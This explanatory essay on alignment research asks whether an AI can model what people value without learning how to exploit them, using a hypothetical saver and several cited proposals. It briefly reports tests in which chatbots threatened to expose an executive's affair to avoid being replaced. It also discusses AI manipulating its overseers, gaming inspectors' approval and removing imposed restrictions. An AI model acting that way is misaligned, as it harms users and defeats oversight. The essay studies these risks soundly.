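# Restricted human models: can an AI learn what people want without learning how to exploit them?

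## What a model of a person contains

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents or predicts what people want, believe, mean or do. An assistant needs one to be of much use, and systems often acquire one whether or not their developers intended it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want, have proposed a restricted human model. It would include a person's values, concepts and the meaning of her instructions, but leave out the knowledge that lets a system exploit her. Other researchers doubt that anyone can build one, or think a different precaution would work better.

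### One request for help with money

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting some American users connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. Its announcement, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), includes a sample conversation in which the user wants a plan to "save a little bit more" over the next few months. Anthropic released a similar product nearly six months later, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026).

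Suppose the user is a woman called Dana. An assistant in this position might know:

- what she values: a cushion in case she loses her job, and also her regular dinners with friends
- what she means by "save": money set aside each month, without a regime that makes her miserable
- what she will probably do: keep to a budget for ten days and then start ordering takeaway
- which sales pitch would break her resolve: a late-night message with a countdown clock and the boots she looked at last week
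- how she in particular would answer any question, including questions nobody has asked her yet

OpenAI's demonstration covers much of this list. With accounts connected, ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, and it can store what the user says about her goals. The sample reply treats "a little bit more" as a request for something gentler than a harsh budget. It puts recent spending on dining and drinks at about $1,620 over a little more than three months, proposes a cap of $450 a month, and suggests waiting 24 hours before any purchase above $75. The waiting rule suits someone who buys on impulse, so the advice rests on a guess that the user has this weakness. ChatGPT uses the guess for her benefit, but a shop could use the same guess to pressure her into buying with a countdown clock.

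OpenAI also shows ChatGPT's reply without access to the accounts. That reply relies on generalities, such as where most people's extra savings come from, so it draws on a population-level model, a model of what people in general want or do. The reply based on the user's own transactions draws on an individual-level model.

Pragmatic interpretation is working out what Dana means from her words, the context and what else she could have said. A response model predicts how her beliefs, wants or actions will change when the system says or does something. The assistant needs a response model to guess whether she will stick to a weekly target better than a monthly one, and the shop needs one to time its message. A vulnerability is a feature of a person, such as Dana's weakness for countdown clocks, that lets influence succeed without giving that person a good reason or a benefit. Manipulation is,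 roughly, influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement.

Emulation means simulating a particular person closely enough to predict their answers or choices. A system with a good emulation of Dana could test a hundred pitches on it and send her only the one that worked.

Most of what a model of a person contains draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason with them. People use this ability so constantly that they rarely notice it. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you: he is probably angry with you, and this is not a good thing. A programmer might never think to write that down. The example contains two separate pieces of knowledge, a reading of the man's state of mind and a judgement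 that this state is unwelcome.

### Values, planner and policy

Much of the theory uses three symbols, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define as follows. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and stands for what the person values. The policy π specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner p is whatever turns the values into the behaviour:

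p(R) = π

The planner, in their words, "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". In Dana's case, R covers how much she cares about the cushion, the dinners and the boots, if we take her values to be what she would want on reflection. The takeaway on day eleven is part of π. Her optimism about next month, her forgetfulness and the pull of whatever she can have right now are part of p. Biases are the ways the planner departs from the choices that would serve R best.

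The same R can produce different choices. Say that Dana values money and nothing else, so that more dollars are always better, and offer her $100 today or $110 tomorrow. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this choice to illustrate hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of human impatience. In its simplest form it divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Compare a planner that ignores delay with one that discounts in this way:

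- No discounting: 100 today against 110 tomorrow, so she waits.
- Hyperbolic discounting: 100/(1 + 0) = 100 today against 110/(1 + 1) = 55 tomorrow, so she takes the $100.

If both offers are moved thirty days into the future, a person with the impatient planner compares 100/31, about 3.23, with 110/32, about 3.44, and prefers to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the choice is again between money now and money tomorrow, and she switches to the smaller sum. She makes plans and then abandons them, even though her R stays the same.

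How a person copes with temptation depends on whether she predicts it. Evans and colleagues describe two people, Alice and Beth, who both want to eat at a vegetarian café. Alice takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth predicts that she would go in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. They call Alice's planner Naive and Beth's Sophisticated. A Naive saver intends to put aside whatever is left at the end of the month, while a Sophisticated one sets up a transfer for payday, as the sample reply from OpenAI recommends.

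*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a "resolute" type, who sticks to the preferences she had at the start. The paper also proves that resolute, naive and sophisticated behaviour are all the same as optimal behaviour under exponential discounting, where each day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. They can differ only when the discounting takes another form, as it does in the hyperbolic model.

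A model can therefore predict π well without determining R. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that correctly predicts she will smoke tomorrow may still be wrong about her values.

The response model overlaps with π because the assistant's messages are among the situations Dana meets, and a complete π would specify what she does after each of them. Gorman and Armstrong therefore treat knowledge of π as a source of power over people. They add that the three quantities are connected, so a system that learns R or p can work out much of π. A response model also covers changes in what Dana believes and wants, whereas the equation above holds R fixed.

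### How systems come by their human models

Large language models acquire most of their models of people in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. Representing what a writer wants and thinks makes it easier to predict how a letter of complaint continues. The same body of writing includes advertisements, love letters and swindles. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the risks of such models, considers an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual environment much less likely to develop them than one trained on human writing. During a conversation, a language model may also form a user model, a set of inferences about the person it is talking to, held in its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes the text).

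A second source is the reward model. Developers collect human judgements of a system's outputs, often by asking people which of two replies is better, and train a separate model to predict those judgements as a score. They then use the score to train or steer the main system. Despite its name, a reward model is a model of these judgements, not of R. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes people's actual preferences, meaning what they want on reflection, from the procedures by which they evaluate things, such as approving of what looks good when they have limited information and little time. Its example of a human model is an accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes, which is close to a reward model. If Dana rates the plan that is kind about her shopping above the one that would fill her savings account, the reward model learns to give the kinder plan the higher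 score.

A more theoretical approach starts from behaviour. While reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a given reward, inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from what a person does, usually by assuming that she acts optimally or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a game played by a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, but the robot's payoff is her reward, so it treats her actions as evidence about the goal it has to serve. The robot does not adopt her desires as its own. If it watches people in the morning, it should learn that they want coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets the game in a kitchen, where the robot does not know which recipe the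 person has in mind and both players score 1 if they make it.

The 2016 paper works through a small example with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. Suppose she makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. If the robot sees two staples, it narrows θ to the range from 0 to 1/3 and acts on the average, 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

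The human can also use her move to teach the robot. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes she picks whatever is worth most to her on her own turn. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and one of each would be worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own turn to send the robot a clearer signal.

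Even this robot needs some assumption about p. In simulations on a grid, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. The robot learned nothing from watching her if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, it could not tell many goals apart because the same path was optimal for all of them. It served her best when it expected her to be fairly competent and somewhat noisy.

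### The question and three answers to it

Can an AI system know what Dana values and what she means without also knowing how to exploit her? This question has two forms, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

The first form of the question is whether anything, in a person's behaviour or outside it, can settle in principle which features belong to R and which to p. Dana's choice to take the $100 fits two accounts. She may value the larger sum more and have an impatient planner, or money today may be worth more to her and she planned perfectly.

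The second form concerns whether developers can leave out or remove one component of a trained system's human model while the other keeps working. A clear conceptual distinction between the two may be of little help if training stores both kinds of knowledge in the same place. Conversely, developers might be able to remove some well-known persuasion tricks without a complete theory of what counts as a value.

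One answer is to restrict the model. Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system that is still in development, or has limited power, should know as much as possible about R and as little as possible about p and π. They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an older, related idea, an AI that carries out limited tasks and can model minds only in ways its designers have approved. Arbital compares it to the behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's school, who avoided talking about what goes on inside the head. One version would let the AI understand some of its programmers' intentions, but not enough of their psychology to manipulate them.

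Another answer is to exclude human models as far as the task allows. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls for much more practical work on AI that does without them, though it does not claim that its arguments are decisive. It also suggests that developers should model people very well if modelling them is a good idea, and otherwise not at all. Without a human model, Dana would get something like a calculator that adds up her transactions and leaves the judgement to her.

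The remaining answer is to restrict the AI's incentives rather than its model of the person. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the robot may learn anything about the human, and the safeguard is what the robot is rewarded for. An assistant whose reward tracked what Dana wants on reflection could know all about the boots and the countdown clock, but would gain nothing by using them against her.

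## The case for a model that knows what people want but not where they are weak

The idea of limiting what an AI knows about people goes back at least to *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, mentioned a "behaviorist genie", an AI with a limit on how detailed its models of people can be. In 2022, Gorman and Armstrong proposed sorting knowledge about people by kind, so that a system learns people's values before their biases.

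### A limit on detail

A behaviorist genie could use only the models of people that its designers had approved, but it could still understand matter and technology extremely well. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, it might even be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

Arbital lists four dangers that this might help with:

- "mindcrime", where the AI's model of a person is so detailed that the model is itself a conscious being, which the AI could then harm
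- the AI deceiving or manipulating its programmers
- the AI repeatedly improving itself
- the AI modelling distant, hostile superintelligences, which might find a way to influence it

Manipulation is only one of the four, and the worry is about programmers more than customers like Dana.

Arbital describes two designs. One is an AI that may be able to rewrite itself, but detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and sends it to the approved models. The other is an AI that doesn't improve itself and runs on algorithms its programmers know. The programmers shape its abilities carefully so that it is bad at modelling humans.

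The self-rewriting design has a long list of requirements:

- a test for whether a computation might be a person, with no loopholes, that still lets through enough harmless computations for the AI to think
- a version of this test that works on every subprogram and every change the AI might make to itself
- a class of human models that clearly aren't conscious, and a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human
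- a way to tell when the AI is modelling a distant civilisation, and to stop it
- a way to keep these limits in place as the AI changes itself

Telling when an AI is modelling a human is harder than it may sound, because Arbital's definition includes models of anything humans partly affect. Dana's bank balance, traffic and the price of bread would all count.

The design without self-improvement could rely more on supervision. Human monitors would have to approve each new subject before the AI could model it, and they would never approve the subject of manipulating programmers. Arbital warns that this would take a lot of vigilance. If the AI asked to model a new subject every second, the monitors would have 86,400 requests to check each day.

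The proposal comes closest to a restricted human model in its special case for programmers, whose intentions the AI could partly understand without being able to manipulate them. Arbital mentions this in a parenthesis and doesn't explain how to build it. It requires a level of detail at which an AI understands a request but can't yet manipulate the person who made it. Such a level may not exist, since some manipulation needs very little detail. The shop's countdown clock works on Dana because deadlines make many people buy, and even a crude model of people could include that.

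It's also unclear how detailed an AI's model of people must be for it to follow instructions. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, debated this in the comments on Arbital. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without predicting its user well. To obey "do no harm", for example, it would have to predict what the user would describe as a harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It could try to avoid needless effects and report any large effects it expected so that a person could check them, rather than predict what counts as harm.

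Yudkowsky's reply works best for tasks with a physical result that someone can inspect. It helps less with Dana's request to save a little more, because most of what the request means depends on Dana.

### Hiding one fact among many

To keep such a limit in place, designers would need what Yudkowsky calls an epistemic exclusion. This is a hypothetical restriction that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or limits it to a class of models that can't make the best possible predictions. If the restriction is "reflectively stable", the AI doesn't want to get around it. According to Yudkowsky, nobody had investigated how to build a stable one as of 2015.

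Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except what is inside your basement. Such an AI is hard to build because most facts are linked to many others. The contents of the basement affect your electricity bill and what you buy at the hardware store, so the AI can predict those things better by working out what is down there. Yudkowsky expects that many simple solutions would lead the AI to build something that does the same job as a model of the basement without technically being one.

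He gives a similar example from arithmetic. Suppose you want a brilliant mathematician who never learns whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to avoid adding up the digits, because they come to 9, which shows that 333 is divisible by 9. Asking for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1) would also be a problem, because the answer is 333.

Dana's weakness for countdown clocks could be just as hard to hide. Suppose developers train an assistant with access to her email to forecast her balance. Its forecasts will improve if some number inside it goes up whenever a sale is about to end. That number would then indicate when she is vulnerable, even if nobody had labelled it that way.

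Yudkowsky adds that a useful exclusion might not have to be perfect. To prevent a particular harm, designers might accept slightly worse predictions about everything else in exchange for very poor predictions about the excluded subject. This seems reasonable for the basement. With people, it depends on how accurate a model has to be before it becomes dangerous, and the countdown clock suggests that even a rough model is sometimes dangerous.

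A capable AI might also remove the restriction. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI whose designers have stopped it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI notices a strange gap in its thinking. Its designers may have put it there to protect the AI, but a hostile superintelligence could have done so while pretending to be them. The AI cares about the real humans, so it feels obliged to remove the block and check. The post concedes that this is only one scenario, with obvious objections to generalising from it. The argument would apply to human models only if the AI had a similarly strong reason to investigate. An assistant that wants to help Dana might have one, because it could help her more if it understood her better.

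### Whether the restriction is worth its price

In a comment on the behaviorist genie, Christiano wrote that he could imagine the concept becoming relevant one day, but thought this so unlikely that researchers should leave it until they run out of urgent problems. His two reasons are recorded on Arbital.

The first is that the restriction would make an AI far less useful, and he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss for safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and the world was either very well coordinated or had been taken over by a very well-coordinated group.

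He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI but ran into trouble once it started thinking about people. He thought that would be a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause harm one way or another.

Events have supported Christiano's prediction about what people will accept. Developers now connect assistants to their users' bank accounts, which is close to the opposite of a behaviorist genie. His second argument is less decisive. Arbital says that a behaviorist genie would still require solutions to most of the other safety problems. Developers might want an AI to know less about them if they expect their other precautions to have undiscovered flaws, even if they agree with Christiano that such a flaw would be alarming.

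Yudkowsky later returned to the idea in fiction. In *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, which *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* attributes to him, a fictional world prepares safeguards for a limited AI that it might have to build in an emergency. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints these safeguards. One, called "Behaviorism", is that the AI "shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail". Another is that the AI should keep different subjects apart, so that it doesn't think about its operators while working out how to build a molecular tool. This second safeguard is weaker, since the AI can have a model of its operators as long as it doesn't use it for everything.

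The list also includes a warning against giving the AI a full account of what people value. A system that maximises people's true values is very close to one that minimises them, because both need the same knowledge and differ only in their goal. An error that flipped one sign could turn the first into the second. Another AI could also blackmail the maximising system by threatening what it values most. Gorman and Armstrong, by contrast, think a system should know as much about people's values as possible.

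### Values first, biases last

Gorman and Armstrong consider knowledge of values (R) the safest kind for a system with limited power to have, followed by knowledge of behaviour (π) and then of biases (p). They think the worst case is a system that knows only p.

The argument for the ranking is based on bargaining. Suppose a system wants something from Dana. If it knows only what she values, it has to offer her a decent trade, whereas a system that knows only her biases has nothing to offer and can only exploit those biases. Knowing π makes the system more powerful in both cases.

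The bargaining argument leaves out threats. A system that has learned what a person values can infer what she would give up to protect something as well as to get it. If it has learned that Dana wants savings in case she loses her job, it can offer to help her build them, but it can also frighten her with talk of layoffs or threaten to drain her account.

Gorman and Armstrong also argue that a system still in development should learn people's values before it gains much power over them. Developers can't write down in advance every assumption the system needs to work out what people value. One such assumption might be that moral values are more important than preferences about taste. So developers try some assumptions, see what the system does, and correct it. Until they finish, the system's goals are partly wrong, and if it can already predict and influence its developers, it might stop them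 from making further corrections.

They conclude that a system should learn values directly rather than start with a model of people's biases and use it to infer values from behaviour. Since behaviour alone does not determine values, the system would need another source of information about them.

### A simulated video recommender

To illustrate the ranking, Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day to a user. The system gets a reward of 1 if she watches the video to the end and 0 if she doesn't.

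Each day, it chooses from 1,000 randomly generated videos. Every video has five features related to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers and listicles. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1. The user has ten matching numbers, five for what she enjoys and five for the tricks that work on her.

The simulation then measures two distances. ΔR is the distance between the video's preference features and the user's preferences, and Δp is the same distance for irrationalities. The probability that she watches to the end is

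exp(−ΔR² − Δp²)

The probability is 1 if both distances are zero, and it falls as either one grows. Watching a video is worth 10 − 100ΔR² to the user, and doing something else is worth 0, so she gains from watching only if ΔR² is below 0.1. The tricks affect whether she watches, but not the value she gets from it.

Here are two made-up videos to show how the formulas work:

| Video | ΔR² | Δp² | Chance she finishes it | Value to her if she does |
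| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A good documentary | 0.05 | 0.60 | exp(−0.65), about 52% | +5 |
| A mediocre cliff-hanger | 0.15 | 0.10 | exp(−0.25), about 78% | −5 |

A system that knows everything about the user recommends the cliff-hanger if its goal is completed views, and the documentary if its goal is to give her the video she would most enjoy.

Gorman and Armstrong compared five systems and averaged the results over 150 users. Four optimized for completed views and started with different information about the user: none, only her preferences, only her irrationalities, or both. The fifth was an "aligned" system that always picked the video closest to her preferences.

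The system given both users' preferences and their irrationalities got users to finish about 77% of its videos. The aligned system got them to finish about 46%, because the videos people would most enjoy aren't always the ones they will watch. But users of the aligned system gained about 3 points of reward, while users of the system given both lost about 2.4. All four systems that optimized for completed views left their users worse off than if they had done something else. Of these, the one given only preferences at the start did the least damage, at least early on, while the one given only irrationalities began by exploiting them as much as it could.

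### What the simulation can support

The gap between −2.4 and +3 is weak evidence of how dangerous it is to know people's weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong describe the aligned system as omniscient too, so it has the same knowledge as the all-knowing system but a different goal. The evidence for their ranking comes from comparing the system that starts with preferences to the one that starts with irrationalities.

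In this model, a system can use knowledge of a user's irrationalities to help her. Say one video is worth 7 points to her and has a 42% chance of keeping her attention, while another is worth 5 points and has a 70% chance. The first gives her 2.9 points on average and the second gives her 3.5. A system built to benefit her should choose the second, but it needs some information about her irrationalities to identify it as the better choice. The 24-hour wait before Dana's larger purchases works the same way.

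Whether users end up worse off also depends on the numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose. A loss of 2.4 points implies that the all-knowing system picked videos with a ΔR² of around 0.13, only slightly past the break-even point of 0.1. If watching were worth 15 − 100ΔR², the same videos would have left users better off, though the aligned system would still have done better. For evidence from real users, Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment in which people sometimes clicked on links because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. The experiment shows that a system can make people worse off by maximising clicks, but it doesn't test whether knowledge of biases is more dangerous than knowledge of values.

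A more basic limitation is that the simulation assumes preferences and irrationalities are separate. Each video has five features of each kind, with no overlap. In real life, a cliff-hanger may be both a trick to keep people watching and part of a story they enjoy. The formula for watching also treats both kinds of feature the same way, so swapping the labels would change neither the probabilities nor what the recommender could learn from what people watch. The labels matter only in the formula for the user's reward, which the recommender has no access to. The simulation shows what might happen if someone had already sorted a person's features into values and weaknesses, but not whether anyone could sort them.

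The restriction also loses its effect as the system observes the user. Suppose a system knows her preferences and recommends videos with a ΔR² of 0.05. If only preferences mattered, she would finish about 95% of them. If she finishes only half, the remaining five features must explain why, and the system can compare the videos she finished with the ones she abandoned to learn which tricks affect her. It then starts choosing videos that she likes less but is more likely to watch. The benefit to her shrinks until the system behaves much like the one that knew everything from the start.

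This can happen quickly. In another version of the simulation, the system understands more of what its data mean, so each time the user rejects a video, it learns one of her ten numbers. At first it performs about as badly as the system that knows nothing, but it then overtakes the systems that began with only her preferences or only her irrationalities. Gorman and Armstrong worry that a real system could accumulate a lot of data it doesn't understand, then suddenly become much more powerful once it learns what the data mean.

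A temporary restriction may be enough for the argument about timing, since it would only need to last until developers had corrected the system's goals. It helps much less with a commercial recommender whose owner keeps rewarding it for completed views.

### Keeping the textbooks out of training

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Martin Skladany applies a similar idea to language models. He wants lawmakers to ban developers from training AI on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience, and calls such bans "datarails". The forbidden topics would include framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and present bias, along with research on how time pressure and rewards affect decisions. Developers would have to document what they left out and let inspectors look at random samples of their training data. Governments could also try to get models to reveal forbidden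 knowledge, and pay outside hackers who succeed.

He argues that removing information before training is easier than anticipating every harmful thing a model might say afterwards. He points out that people have talked chatbots into giving bomb-making instructions despite developers' safeguards. He would allow exceptions for some medical and public health research and for specialised educational tools, as long as developers kept those tools separate from other AI systems.

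Skladany admits that an AI might discover human weaknesses on its own by looking at how people communicate. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because advertisements and scams exploit the same weaknesses that behavioural economics textbooks name, and his ban would leave most of that material in place. The ban would also remove research that an assistant could use to help someone like Dana save.

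His opening example shows how much the ban would miss. In tests Anthropic published in summer 2025, chatbots with access to an executive's emails learned that he was having an affair and that they were about to be replaced, and they often threatened to expose him. A model can do this without research on loss aversion if it knows that people usually want to keep affairs secret, which is knowledge of what they want.

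Some researchers now address the same tension by choosing more carefully what an AI should serve. *Position* (2026) argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, because raw preferences often reproduce failings that people say they want to escape. An AI could follow this advice and still know all about those failings.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each individual prefers. It acknowledges that a model that understands a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could write extremely persuasive messages for that user and gradually shift their preferences in ways that suit a company or a political cause. It treats this as a risk of learning individual preferences at all, whereas Gorman and Armstrong's proposal depends on a system being able to learn a user's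 values without learning their biases and vulnerabilities.

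## The case for keeping models of people out altogether

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) is by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment. They advise modeling people very well or not at all, which rules out a restricted human model. They call the choice a "configuration bit", a switch with two positions, and think developers should probably set it early in a system's design.

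Kumar and Garrabrant also doubt that a system would acquire people's values in the first place, because its human model would capture what people approve of, which can differ from what they want on reflection. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

### Why approval is weaker evidence when the system can predict it

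Suppose developers want an AGI to design the public transport for a new city. They aren't sure it is safe, so they run it in a sealed-off test environment on data from an invented city, then from stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Should the developers run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes?

Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether a design that looks good is actually good depends partly on whether the system models people. A system that doesn't model people has no way to aim at looking good to them, so a design that looks good probably is good. If the system does model people, its design may be partly good at transport and partly good at winning approval. The tests can't separate the two, because the inspectors also go by what looks good to them.

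As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system knows what inspectors look for and gets 80% of its bad designs past them, that chance drops to about 53%.

Kumar and Garrabrant say the developers lose an independent audit. They compare it to an exam, which is a better test of students who studied the subject than of those who studied past papers. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the essay compares human approval to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training to check a model on something new.

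Even without human models, the audit isn't fully independent, because developers who reject a flawed design, change the system and try again end up favouring systems whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the one human models create, because it acts only when developers revise the system, while a system that models people can aim for their approval every time it searches for a design.

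One reader objected that transport is an unusually easy example because it has measures such as travel time and reliability, while most of what people value has none. This limits the argument, because a system without a human model needs a goal that somebody can write down. Human judgement then serves as a second check on whether the goal was right. Dana's request to save a little more has no such goal. Only Dana can tell whether a plan would make her miserable, so her approval is both the main source of information about the task and the check on the result.

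### What "close to manipulation" means

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument concerns bugs. Developers who make mistakes will probably still build something similar to the system they intended, so they want all similar systems to be safe too. But "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space" (the range of possible systems, arranged by similarity), because a system that predicts people accurately already has most of what it needs to manipulate them.

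OpenAI had a small bug of this general kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the model for text that people would rate poorly. Flipping the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped a second term, which kept the text fluent. OpenAI had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. The model learned to produce such bad output because the ratings contained information about what people considered bad.

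This argument is about how bad an accident could be, and gives little reason to think accidents would be rarer without human models. As the Alignment Newsletter points out, an AI without them could still cause human extinction if it pursued an unrelated goal and treated people as obstacles. An AI with human models might instead try to make people suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant share the earlier worries about blackmail and about whether models of people could themselves suffer. They add that modelling people might produce parts of a system that pursue their own goals, though they think human models increase this risk only a little.

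In 2021, Garrabrant discussed the essay with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, and defined "close" more precisely. Two kinds of thinking are close if an overseer inspecting a system's internals would struggle to tell them apart. He thought that with twenty years of serious work, researchers might be able to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from an AI thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that thinks about people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. This had become his strongest reason for avoiding human models, and he said the 2019 essay had left it out.

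If Garrabrant is right, a restricted human model puts the boundary in the wrong place. He would let an AI think about physics but not about people. Gorman and Armstrong would let it learn people's values but not their biases, which requires someone to check what kind of thinking about people the system is doing. Suppose an assistant works out that Dana gives in to temptation after about ten days. It might do so to schedule a reminder or an advertisement, and the calculation could look the same in both cases.

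Garrabrant's own boundary also depended on a tool that didn't exist. In one method for making credit scores fairer, developers test whether they can work out applicants' race from the last layer of a neural network, then train the network until they can't. Garrabrant wanted something similar, but much better, for thoughts about people. It might look for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, between the system and human beings. But he said the version of this concept he needed hadn't been invented yet.

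### The task and the feedback

Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system whose job involves people, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He preferred to think of human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10, with a system's position depending mainly on its task and much less on the source of its training feedback. For example, he thought developers could use iterated amplification to build an excellent physics AI that knew little about people. In this training method, people break hard problems into easier ones with help from an AI, and the AI learns from the results.

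Garrabrant replied that iterated amplification also asks people to oversee how the AI reasons, which could teach the AI about those people even when the task is physics. Shah agreed and restated the point as a difference between feedback on results and feedback on process. A teacher who comments on every step of a student's work reveals much more about what she finds clear, suspicious or convincing than one who only marks the final answers.

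Shah guessed that feedback on process might multiply a physics AI's information about people by ten, a number he admitted making up. He guessed that it would add about 1% for an AI that works in sales or marketing, because the task already contains so much information about people.

Removing this feedback is also risky. An AI that can't learn from people how to reason has to work it out for itself, perhaps through a long search resembling evolution, and its reasoning may be alien and hard to follow. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger, but he wasn't confident about which danger was greater. No existing plan satisfied him, so he wanted researchers to look into both. Shah thought the route through human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work, once he took into account whether anyone could carry out the plan. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering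 and away from sales and marketing.

Shah also expected the protection to weaken as systems improved. An AI somewhat smarter than people would struggle to trick them if it knew nothing about them, but a vastly smarter one might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on the approach forever either, but he hoped it could produce technology that would make a safer one possible.

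### How much usefulness is lost

Shah had made a more basic objection in a long comment on the essay in 2019, which he summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. People want very specific behaviour from AI, so an AI needs a lot of information from them about what to do. If it understands all that information, it has a human model, even if only an implicit one. Without a human model it won't be very useful, and people will use something else.

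His comment puts this in terms of bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If an assistant could give Dana any of 1,024 budgets, ten bits about what she wants would be enough to pick one, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An assistant that had to stop after three bits, having learned only what almost everyone wants from a budget, would still have 128 to choose from.

Shah concluded that research on AI without human models would matter only in unusual circumstances, such as if countries and companies coordinated well enough to give up the most useful systems, or if one developer were so far ahead that it could do without them.

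The objection is much stronger for an assistant than for a Go program, because a few rules fully define winning at Go and the program can learn by playing against itself. It is also stronger against excluding human models than against restricting them. Shah's comment assumes that an AI that understands what people want brings all the dangers in the essay. Gorman and Armstrong would dispute this, since the ten bits that pick out Dana's budget need not include her weakness for countdown clocks.

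Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated part of the objection. They accept that a system able to prove any theorem, or build things atom by atom, wouldn't obviously lead to a better future, because someone would still have to connect its abilities to what people want. Written goals usually leave out things people care about, and they knew of no way for a machine to fill the gaps without modelling people. Copying parts of human thinking may also be the best way to do some tasks, and those parts could carry human preferences with them.

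The most serious difficulty with keeping human models out is that they can be implicit. A transport system is for people, so even a description of the task of designing one contains information about them. A timetable with a morning rush hour is evidence of when people start work, and the distance between bus stops is evidence of how far they will walk. Even a more abstract task, such as a puzzle, contains information about whoever designed it.

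Another reader took this further and argued that practically every useful concept is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. Someone replied that the aim was to avoid particular dangers, not to remove all human influence. This seems right, but it undermines the idea that models of people are either entirely present or entirely absent. If a system can safely contain some information about people, developers have to decide which information and how much, as they would with a restricted human model.

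### An AI that only does science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one way to exclude models of people, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internals, to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else.

Hubinger doesn't think the training goal is safe in itself, because he expects that the best possible STEM AI would have goals that put it in conflict with people. The proposal therefore relies on preventing such goals from developing in practice. Limiting the model's subject matter isn't quite enough, because the model could create another one that reasons about the outside world.

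He suggests that developers could deal with this either by trying to stop the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or by making any such search "myopic", meaning that it judges an output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's later consequences. He hopes both would be easier without human models, because modelling agents may make a model more like an agent itself.

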